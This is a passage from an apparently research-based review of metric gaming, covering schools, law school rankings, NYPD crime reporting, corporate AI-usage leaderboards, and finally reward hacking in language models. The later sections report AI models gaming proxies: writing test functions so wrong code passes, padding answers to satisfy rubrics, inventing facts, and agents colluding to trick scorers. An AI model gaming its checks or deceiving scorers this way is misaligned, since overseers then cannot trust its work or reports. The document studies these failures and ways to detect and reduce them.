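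The way results are scored also matters. The Kenyan formula offered a large gain for getting one more pupil to sit the examination, even if that pupil learned nothing. In Andhra Pradesh, a pupil who took the first test but missed the last one counted as having made no progress in the first year, and as having fallen 5 points in the second. About the same share of pupils missed the final test with and without the bonus. Teachers also had reason to help every pupil, because the bonus depended on average progress rather than on the number who passed a cut-off. Pupils at every level of initial ability gained.

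Independent measurement makes results harder to falsify. In Andhra Pradesh, outside teams gave the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. In Kenya, teachers from other schools often supervised the examinations, and staff at one prize school colluded with the supervisors to help pupils cheat. Glewwe and colleagues looked for the suspicious answer patterns that Jacob and Levitt had used in Chicago and found little sign of wider cheating. But even when rewarded work is measured accurately, unrewarded work can suffer, as it did in the Chinese factories, which counted output correctly but still saw quality fall.

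Observing unrewarded work may be enough to keep people from neglecting it. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on jobs where managers could see the quality of the work, in which a quantity bonus did not reduce quality. They also describe a study of an economics journal that paid referees to meet a deadline. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were no worse, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

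### How well the multitask model did

The hourly-paid factory workers did more of the measured work and less of the unmeasured work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts when tasks compete for effort. The smaller response of workers already on piece rates does not follow from the basic model. Hong and colleagues derived it by adding assumptions about how quickly extra effort becomes more tiring.

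The model can also explain the gains in science and social studies in Andhra Pradesh, if teaching one subject well helps pupils with another. But because it allows unrewarded work to either improve or deteriorate, it is hard to refute unless researchers can predict which will happen. Muralidharan and Sundararaman gave reasons to expect the bonus to help in India. Many teachers were doing so little that extra effort was likely to outweigh any distortion, and ordinary good teaching there was already similar to preparing pupils for exams.

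The Kenyan results fit the simplest version of the model less well. If exam preparation had competed with other teaching, pupils' broader learning should have suffered, but it did not measurably fall. This may be because much of the improvement came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, which takes little time away from teaching. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a small loss.

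The model does not explain why the letter in the Chinese factories raised output without any money. It also assumes that workers understand the scheme from the start, whereas some Kenyan teachers learned only at the first prize ceremony that absent pupils reduced their chances of winning. The effect on the prize score grew from 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in the second year.

There was no sign in Rajasthan that paying teachers to attend made them less willing to teach. *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (Organizations and Markets, 2015) describes another theory, with some experimental support, that workers can take the offer of a piece rate as a sign that their employer is good at monitoring them. This could discourage them from neglecting other tasks, but it is less likely to have done so in the Chinese factories, where workers knew that inspections were light and could not be traced to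 them.

### Other trials and syntheses

Rewards for test scores do not always raise those scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, that found no effect on pupils' learning. In Rwanda, researchers ran a trial in 164 primary schools between 2015 and 2018. According to IPA's *How Rwanda Tied Teacher Pay to Student Learning*, some schools offered contracts that rewarded the overall quality of teaching as well as pupils' progress. Such a contract measures more of a teacher's work than a bonus for test scores alone does.

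*The Impact of Teacher Performance Pay Programs on Student Academic Achievement*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies presented at a conference in April 2026, reports an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations in maths and an average loss of 0.33 in language. The loss is not clear evidence of output distortion, because many schemes reward both subjects, as the one in Andhra Pradesh did, rather than maths alone. The meta-analysis also found team rewards more effective in primary schools, whereas in Andhra Pradesh individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years and school-wide bonuses by 0.15.

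A synthesis of several studies may not give the same answer as a single trial. The Fordham Institute's *Does teacher merit pay affect student test scores* describes an earlier synthesis of 44 studies, only a quarter of which were randomised trials. Both syntheses also concentrate on test scores, which the schemes usually reward, so they provide little evidence about whether teachers neglect other work.

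### Short trials and new targets

Staff need time to learn how to manipulate a measure, and these trials were short. Each Chinese worker had the bonus for only about a day, and the two school-test trials lasted two years. In Andhra Pradesh, the researchers knew of no cheating in the first year and found two cases in the second. Muralidharan and Sundararaman expected teachers to become more sophisticated about the formula if the government adopted it permanently.

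A short trial can also miss benefits. Teachers who know that a scheme will soon end have less reason to work on their pupils' long-term learning, and a temporary bonus will not attract better teachers to the profession. The Rajasthan scheme continued after the trial, with a smaller effect. Four years after it began, teacher attendance was 72 per cent in schools with cameras and 61 per cent in the others, a gap of 11 percentage points, down from 21.

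None of the trials fully tested what happens when a controller responds to good results by demanding more. Andhra Pradesh came closest, because the first year's final scores set the second year's targets. This gave teachers some reason to hold back, as the ratchet effect predicts, but the organisers had told them only that the scheme would probably continue. Scores still rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the first year. In December 2006 Seva Mandir raised its attendance threshold from 10 days to 12, but also raised the minimum pay to 700 rupees and the daily bonus to 70, so teachers earned more at any level of attendance. Average attendance rose only from 17.2 days a month to 17.4.

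Some gains in a trial would also disappear if every school had the same reward. In Kenya, examination results decide which pupils get places in secondary school. If coaching helps pupils in 50 schools win places without learning more, they take those places from pupils elsewhere. If every school coached equally well, the same number of pupils would get places as before.

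## Interviews and fieldwork inside measured organisations

Interviews can show how and why staff changed their work. In Andhra Pradesh, they gave better clues than classroom visits to how teachers had earned their bonuses. The evidence depends, however, on people's memories and on who agrees to talk. The Soviet émigrés Joseph Berliner interviewed described hidden reserves that hardly appear in the archives, but all of them had chosen or been forced to leave the country.

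### Law schools and their rank

The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools every year. In *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2016) studied how the schools responded, using documents, observation and more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students. For much of the period they studied, reputation surveys made up 40 per cent of a school's score, selectivity in admissions 25 per cent, graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar examination 20 per cent, and resources 15 per cent. Deans had to care about the rankings because applicants, donors and university presidents read them, even though nobody had ordered the schools to aim for a higher rank.

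One of the two mechanisms Espeland and Sauder describe is commensuration, the reduction of different qualities to a single scale. A school that trains lawyers for poor rural districts and a school that supplies Wall Street firms do different jobs, but the ranking puts one 40 places above the other. Anything outside the formula, such as evening classes that suit working parents, does not affect a school's rank.

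The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two equally good schools finish a point apart by luck. The higher-ranked school attracts stronger applicants and more money, and people who know little about either school remember its rank when they fill in the next reputation survey. If each point of difference brings advantages worth half a point the next year, the gap halves each year and soon disappears. If it brings 1.2 points, the gap keeps growing. Engineers call this positive feedback because the response adds to the original difference. Admissions data from 1996 to 2003 support part of this account. A school's rank affected applicants' choices and the school's own admissions decisions, and for some schools the resulting change in intake affected their later rank.

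Deans moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high scores on the Law School Admission Test. Schools also spent money on brochures aimed at the academics who filled in the reputation survey.

The median test score became very important in admissions. The U.S. News formula once counted only full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. Moving the 20 lowest scorers out of a full-time class of 200 raises the median by ten places in the order of scores, although the school is teaching the same people. U.S. News later counted part-time students too.

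Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, which left less time to help students find work. Some schools gave unemployed graduates temporary work around the date of the count. If 170 of a school's 200 graduates have jobs, hiring another ten for a few months raises its employment rate from 85 to 90 per cent. U.S. News and the American Bar Association eventually tightened the rules, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. Sauder said this did not stop the gaming and called it "a continual game".

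Temporary jobs timed for the count come close to cheating, but most of the other responses involved no deceit. A dean who offers a scholarship to a high-scoring applicant is competing with other schools for that student, and may sincerely believe that stronger classmates improve everyone's education. An auditor would find accurate records and genuine scholarships, and would discover that poorer students had lost money because of a magazine's formula only by asking the dean or comparing old budgets with new ones. The multitask model assumes that people know what good work is and neglect some of it for a reward, but in the law schools the measure also influenced what staff thought a good school was.

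Interviews alone can't show how much of the change the rankings caused, because tuition fees were rising and schools would have competed for good students anyway. Deans also had a reason to blame the rankings for unpopular decisions of their own. In 2023, after Yale, Harvard and other leading schools stopped cooperating, U.S. News gave much less weight to reputation and admission scores. Employment and bar examination results now made up more than half of the total. These results are closer to what students want from a law school, but giving them more weight makes schools more tempted to turn away applicants who might fail the bar examination.

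### Why the centre did not look

For *Gaming in targetworld* (Hood, 2006), Christopher Hood interviewed senior officials in Whitehall, the centre of British government, about the targets that Tony Blair's government had introduced for public services from 1998. He combined the interviews with documents and found the three kinds of gaming familiar from Soviet planning. He also found that central government had made little effort to look for them.

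According to Boswell and Rodrigues, in *The challenges of implementing targets in UK government*, the prime minister's office and the Treasury had rigorous systems for reporting whether services were meeting their targets. Those systems tracked results, so finding out how a hospital had achieved them would have required a different kind of inspection.

The government also had little to gain from such an inspection. Suppose a service's reported performance rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but half of the rise is false. A minister who orders an inspection will have to announce 80 per cent instead of 90 and answer questions about cheating, even though the service has improved by 10 points. Officials may also have trusted public servants to behave honourably, or accepted some gaming in return for shorter waits.

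Interviews with people at the top are good evidence of what Whitehall wanted to know, but much weaker evidence of how common gaming was, because staff who alter figures have good reason to hide it from Whitehall.

### Crime reports in New York

In 1994 the New York Police Department (NYPD) introduced Compstat, a system of regular meetings at which senior officers question precinct commanders about the latest crime figures. The most important figures cover seven serious offences known as index crimes, including robbery and burglary. Commanders with poor results could lose their posts. By the early 2010s the department was reporting that index crime had fallen by about 80 per cent since 1990.

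John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain who had become a criminologist, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers of the rank of captain and above in 2008. They received 491 replies to about 1,200 anonymous questionnaires, a response rate of about 41 per cent. In *NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010), they reported that commanders in the Compstat era felt much more pressure to reduce index crime. According to Allinson's (2012) review of their book *The Crime Numbers Game*, 160 of the 309 respondents who had served under Compstat knew of changes to crime reports. Of those 160, 78 per cent (about 40 per cent of the 309) thought that at least some of the changes were unethical.

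The retired commanders also described how the crime figures were lowered. Some looked for lower prices for stolen goods so that a theft would fall below $1,000, the threshold for an index crime. According to The New York Times, commanders or their aides sometimes went to crime scenes to persuade victims to change their accounts or not to file a complaint. Statistical tests of the final crime figures could not have revealed these visits.

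City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, a defence of the system published by a conservative think tank, objected that the questionnaire did not ask whether respondents had seen a report being changed or had only heard about it, so dozens of them could have been describing the same few notorious cases. The article also objected that the published results did not say how many earlier captains had known of similar changes, and that the captains' union, some of whose members wanted to get rid of Compstat, had paid for the study.

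A larger survey in 2012 answered some of these objections. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks and received 1,962 replies, or 48 per cent. The table shows the results for the 1,770 whose answers they analysed. The pressure ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
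|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Respondents described officers splitting a robbery into a theft and an assault, both lesser offences, and recording thefts as lost property. The sample came from a list of retirees who had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, so it is unlikely to have consisted mainly of people with a grudge. However, the survey did not confirm one of the main findings from 2008, that Compstat had reduced the pressure to keep accurate statistics. That pressure was about the same after 2002 as before Compstat.

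Eterno and colleagues emphasise the sharp rise in known manipulation, from 34.5 per cent of officers who retired between 1994 and 2001 to 55.5 per cent of those who retired later. This rise could have occurred without any increase in manipulation, because the survey asked both groups to consider only the years from 1994 onwards, which gave the earlier group about four years to report on and the later group about 13. If one in ten of the officers who did not yet know of a case had learned of one each year, 34 per cent would have known after four years and 75 per cent after 13. Officers who retired before 1994 could draw on their whole careers, yet fewer of them knew of a case, so the survey is better evidence of a change when Compstat began than of a change in 2002. Eterno and colleagues' explanation for a later increase is still plausible, because crime had already fallen a long way and commanders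 still had to report further falls. The higher ratings for pressure to downgrade also suggest that conditions worsened after 2002, though they may partly reflect fresher memories and more publicity.

Neither survey can show how far manipulation distorted the crime rate. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures for homicide, robbery, car theft and burglary with insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys, and found what the Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* calls a near-exact correlation. Eterno and Silverman reply that emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90 per cent between 1999 and 2006, while assaults recorded by the police fell by nearly half. Both findings may be right, since assault was not one of Zimring's four crimes and police have more discretion in classifying an assault than a murder. Even if manipulation was extensive, most of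 the fall in crime would still be real. If recorded crime fell from 100 to 20 and the police were hiding a fifth of all crimes by the end, the true figure would be 25, a fall of 75 per cent instead of 80.

In January 2011 the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, asked three former federal prosecutors to review the department's audits of its crime figures. Morganteen (2013) attributes the decision to this research and to press coverage of secret recordings made by an officer, Adrian Schoolcraft. In one recording, a supervisor told officers not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come in and speak to detectives.

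The prosecutors' report, released in July 2013, called the auditing "robust" but recommended better protection against error and manipulation, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013). The report also found that misclassification could appreciably affect some crime rates. Martin (2013), in *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds*, cites a year when reported robberies rose by 4.8 per cent but should have risen by 5.4 per cent. Asked whether officers intentionally manipulated reports, Kelly replied, "from time to time yes."

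City Journal had relied heavily on the department's audits, in which the share of misclassified reports fell from 4.4 per cent in 2000 to 1.5 per cent in 2009. But auditors could check only the reports that officers had written, and the review found few controls to stop an officer from refusing to write one. The supervisor on Schoolcraft's recording had told officers to refuse.

### Ranking staff by their use of AI

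In 2026 staff at some technology companies began using AI tools as much as possible to look productive, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes, and heavy use can be expensive. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held an internal competition that rewarded token use. The head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

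The best-documented case is Amazon's KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for software developers. Heavy users earned badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Some employees had AI agents do pointless tasks to improve their rank. One told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained that they were not using AI enough (*Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*). The usage figures could not have shown that this employee was trying to avoid criticism rather than win a badge.

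Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, announcing internally that the project had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. A spokesperson quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) described KiroRank as an informal tracker built by a group of employees. But Amazon itself had set a target of more than 80 per cent for AI take-up, so staff had reason to think that managers cared about usage.

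Token use is a poor proxy because it measures what a job consumes, not what it produces. Like a Soviet quota set in tonnes, it rewards waste. But Amazon paid for the waste and could see it in its computing bills, whereas a ministry that receives false waiting times may not notice. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T had begun to cap their employees' use of AI by June 2026. These caps limited costs but did not give the companies a better measure of good work.

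Amazon moved to a measure called "normalised deployments", according to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*. A deployment is the release of new code into use, and the measure is meant to track productive software work. This is closer to the goal, but a programmer might still be able to raise a count of releases by splitting one change into several.

Much of the coverage of KiroRank repeats a single Financial Times report based on unnamed insiders, so the number of articles is weak evidence of how many employees cheated. Journalists also had much more reason to report cheating than to report that a leaderboard had persuaded reluctant staff to try a useful tool. Amazon has not published figures that would show whether KiroRank persuaded such staff.

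## Experiments with machine-learning systems

Fieldwork shows how people manipulate a measure, but field researchers can seldom measure the underlying goal well enough to compare the two. In experiments on machine-learning systems, researchers can define the goal themselves and track it alongside the proxy. Some of this work concerns models that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, who then respond to those decisions. In other experiments, developers train an AI system to score well on a proxy, so the AI is itself the controlled system and researchers can test whether gaming requires people.

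### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning fits a model to fixed data, but here the data depend on the model. Let *θ* be the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) the distribution of people and outcomes that appears once the bank uses the model, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) the model's error on case *z*. The "performative risk" is then

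PR(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Changing *θ* changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are tested.

In a loan version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, two equally large groups of borrowers would default at rates of 60 and 40 per cent if the bank had no influence on them. The bank predicts 50 + *g* per cent for one group and 50 − *g* for the other, and each point of *g* moves the actual rates another quarter of a point away from 50. A model fitted to data from before the bank had any influence has a *g* of 10, but once the bank uses it, the rates become 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. The bank retrains the model, the rates move again, and after a few rounds predictions and outcomes agree at 63.3 and 36.7 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that result from its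 use gives the same model.

Another model has a lower performative risk than the stable model. If the bank uses squared error, it gets the lowest average error by predicting default rates of 70 and 30 per cent for the two groups, although the actual rates are then 65 and 35 per cent. These predictions are further from the actual rates than the stable model's, but they move the two groups' rates further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore improve its forecasts by causing extra defaults in the riskier group. Prediction error is only a proxy for what the bank and its customers want.

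Checking predictions against outcomes does not solve this problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent chance of defaulting do default. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model can meet a demanding standard of calibration and still have the worst possible performative risk. Suppose a prediction of 50 per cent leads to terms so harsh that half of the borrowers default, while a prediction of 10 per cent leads to milder terms and a tenth default. Both predictions are calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.25 under the harsh terms and 0.09 under the mild ones.

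Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

*ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. *β* limits how fast the slope of the error function changes when the data or the model change, and *γ* is the function's minimum curvature, so a large *γ* means a sharply defined best model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio exceeds 1, the corrections can grow instead of shrinking, as they can when a thermostat's gain is too high. Sometimes no stable model exists. If a forecast of a clear road attracts enough drivers to jam it, and a forecast of a jam keeps them away, an app that retrains on yesterday's traffic will keep alternating between the two forecasts.

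One of Kydland and Prescott's tax-credit simulations never settled either, and their inflation example shows that a policy can settle on a poor result. Suppose people expect last year's inflation to continue, and each year the government chooses the best inflation rate given that expectation. Inflation rises from zero to 2.5, 3.75 and then 4.4 per cent, and eventually settles at 5. This policy is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, but the loss is twice what it would be under a binding promise of zero inflation. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models must be close together if the data respond only weakly to the model, but in the inflation example the response is not weak.

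They also used real credit records to simulate a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model while applicants try to game it. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by changing features such as their number of open credit lines, though not their age. These changes had no effect on whether they defaulted. How far applicants changed their features depended on *ε*, which the researchers varied from 0.01 to 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds when *ε* was small and diverged when it was too large. Every simulated applicant knew the model exactly and responded by the same formula, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence of how far real borrowers would go.

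### Reward models

Developers cannot write down a formula for how helpful and accurate an AI system's answer is. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that people have to check such qualities carefully, so the company trains another model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. The reward model is the proxy, and it learns to score answers from people's comparisons of pairs of them. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−*g*)), where *g* is the first answer's score minus the second's. A difference of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance, and 2 points an 88 per cent chance.

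Developers can use the scores in two main ways. In "best-of-*n*" sampling, a program draws *n* answers from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation against a proxy can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family to score well on the proxies.

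The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those it gave originally. The gold score followed

- *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

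where *α* describes the early gain and *β* how quickly further optimisation erodes it. For best-of-*n* sampling the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the number of answers drawn determines *d*. The table uses convenient values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
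| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*. If *β* fell from 0.25 to 0.2 in the example, the peak would rise from 1 to 1.25, and the program could draw about 1,400 answers instead of 150 before passing it. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence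 that more capable systems exploit a proxy no more than less capable ones do.

The fall also helps to identify the mechanism, because in the models of selection the gold score never falls if the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy might reward length, and optimisation might then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

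*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Both studies used an AI model's judgements as the truth, so neither could detect a difference between the labels and what people want.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a trained system games its reward. Recent experiments confirm that the proxy score diverges from the goal, but performance on the goal does not always decline. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), models with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from proxy reward models, while two larger ones supplied the "gold" score used to measure the goal. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in the proxy score was not matched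 by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attributed to a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Neither proxy could check facts, and the models' behaviour after training depended on what each proxy rewarded. One proxy, built on a model called Qwen, rewarded confident detail. Models trained on it invented facts about non-existent laws, novels and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, a modest increase compared with 83 to 95 per cent before this training. The other proxy, built on a model called Llama, rewarded a show of diligence and caused a much larger change. Models trained on it left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

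Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did find a decline. They trained models to answer medical questions, and a cheap AI judge marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, which cost about 20 times as much, marked answers to a separate set of medical questions. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent after 240 steps and then fell, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content.

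Models can game a target even in programming tasks, where a computer can test the answer. In an experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), 49.8 per cent of a model's responses combined a wrong solution with a test function written to pass it.

How often a system exploits flaws depends heavily on the task and on what the system can access. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The review treats this as suggestive evidence that such training encourages exploits, but warns against generalising from one family of models.

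### Remedies

One remedy is a better proxy. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 experiments, the share of the proxy gain that was not real fell from 42 per cent with 5,000 training comparisons to 17 per cent with 80,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain is at most

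*σ*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *σ* is the spread in the quality of answers, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit.

In the experiments, the best gold score rose almost linearly with √(ln *M*), so extra data brought rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. The theory gives developers a rough guide to how hard they can optimise, whereas Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But Aouad and colleagues assume that the quality of answers is normally distributed, and a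 developer would also have to know *p*. Their result weakens Maier's argument more as it applies to controlled experiments than as it applies to general-purpose AI.

Developers can also collect fresh human judgements and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimisation into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by *βd* ln *k*. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and they did not test it.

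Yang and colleagues made the proxy less predictable by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. With about half of the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 30.1 per cent in medicine and 57.4 per cent in science, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 per cent when all the criteria were used. The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. In medicine, leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than leaving out none.

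Wang and colleagues tried audits. When they audited an answer, they replaced its proxy score with the gold score, and also penalised the model if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Condition | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| No audit | 66.6 |
| Random audits of 2% of answers, fine rate 50 | 67.2 |
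| Random audits of 20% of answers, fine rate 5 | 71.4 |
| Audits of suspicious answers, fine rate 20 | 73.1 |
| No audit, penalty for long answers | 60.4 |
| No audit, lower of two proxies' scores | 61.4 |

The expected fine was the same in both random schemes, but frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this result to the model's training, which becomes erratic when a few huge fines dominate each adjustment. A hospital manager, unlike the model, can respond to a severe penalty after only hearing about it, so a ministry should be careful about copying the result.

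Simple corrections to the proxy did worse than no audit. Penalising length made answers short, and using the lower of two scores made them long. Neither correction fixed the main weakness, which was that neither proxy could verify facts.

Other remedies restrain the system instead of improving the measure. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, adding a constraint to training (regularisation) suppressed the self-passing tests and kept the gain in accuracy. More training without such changes may not help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning did not correct reward hacking in simple game-like environments.

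### Trained systems and organisations

These experiments show that gaming does not require human motives. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Training a language model against such a reward model makes apologies more common, although the language model has no career to protect and does not resent its controller. Best-of-*n* sampling shows this even more clearly. A program keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers and leaves the language model unchanged, yet the gold score can still fall.

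The same could happen in an organisation whose staff never react to a target. If a ministry promotes the hospital managers with the best figures, it may fill the senior posts with people whose usual way of working happens to produce figures that overstate their hospitals' performance. Removing fear and ambition would not prevent this, because none of the managers need have changed their behaviour.

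Trained systems can also show a threshold effect. When Wang and colleagues audited every answer whose suspicion score passed a fixed cut-off, they found 3.7 per cent more answers just below the cut-off than a smooth curve predicted. The excess was 0.1 per cent under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, and is much smaller than the spike at four hours in English emergency departments. But one would expect it if training favours answers that narrowly escape a fine.

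The comparison has limits. A doctor may miss a target on purpose for a patient's sake, whereas in these experiments only the model's earlier training and the penalty for moving away from it limited optimisation of the proxy. Training also involves far more trial and error. Each of Wang and colleagues' runs scored about 300,000 answers, while a hospital manager may see a few dozen monthly figures in a career. An organisation may therefore never optimise hard enough to reach the falling part of Gao's curve. But staff can read the target's definition and find a loophole without any trials. The experiments also had no ratchet effect, because training scored each answer separately and a good answer did not raise the standard for the next.

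Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to fail once systems could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models could not do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), recent AI agents have reasoned about how they were being scored and worked together on ways to trick the scorer. Such agents resemble the hospital manager who reads a target's definition, so the smooth curves found in smaller models may not predict their behaviour well.

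### The argument against narrow metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) blames recent misbehaviour by AI agents on the way companies train them. He argues that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises imperfect measures, such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and that this produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery, much as pursuing a few growth figures made social media harmful. He adds that companies adjust an entire general-purpose model for each new task, so a skill learned for one measure may distort the model's behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and systems confined to well-defined fields such as legal work.

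The experiments support his claim that optimising a flawed measure produces behaviour nobody asked for, but they give less support to his remedies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning, the kind of field he recommends, on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true score stayed near zero. Yang and colleagues' models also gamed their criteria within medicine and within science. Restricting a system to one field does not improve its measure, but it may limit the damage, because a system that can only draft contracts has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can operate computers.

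A measure can be simple and still be easy to game. A length limit is simple, but it made answers worse. Checking whether a program passes its tests is also simple, but this measure fails if the system can write the tests. Keeping the tests out of the system's reach would help for the same reason that tamper-proof clocks helped on the Rajasthan teachers' cameras. Gao's results support using a larger and more complex reward model for qualities that no simple test captures.

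Acemoglu concedes that nobody can be sure whether training on narrow measures distorts a model's general behaviour, because the models are too complex and opaque. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero fits his suspicion but does not isolate the cause. Researchers could test this better by training a specialised system and a general one on the same measure, then comparing how often each games it and how each behaves on unrelated tasks.
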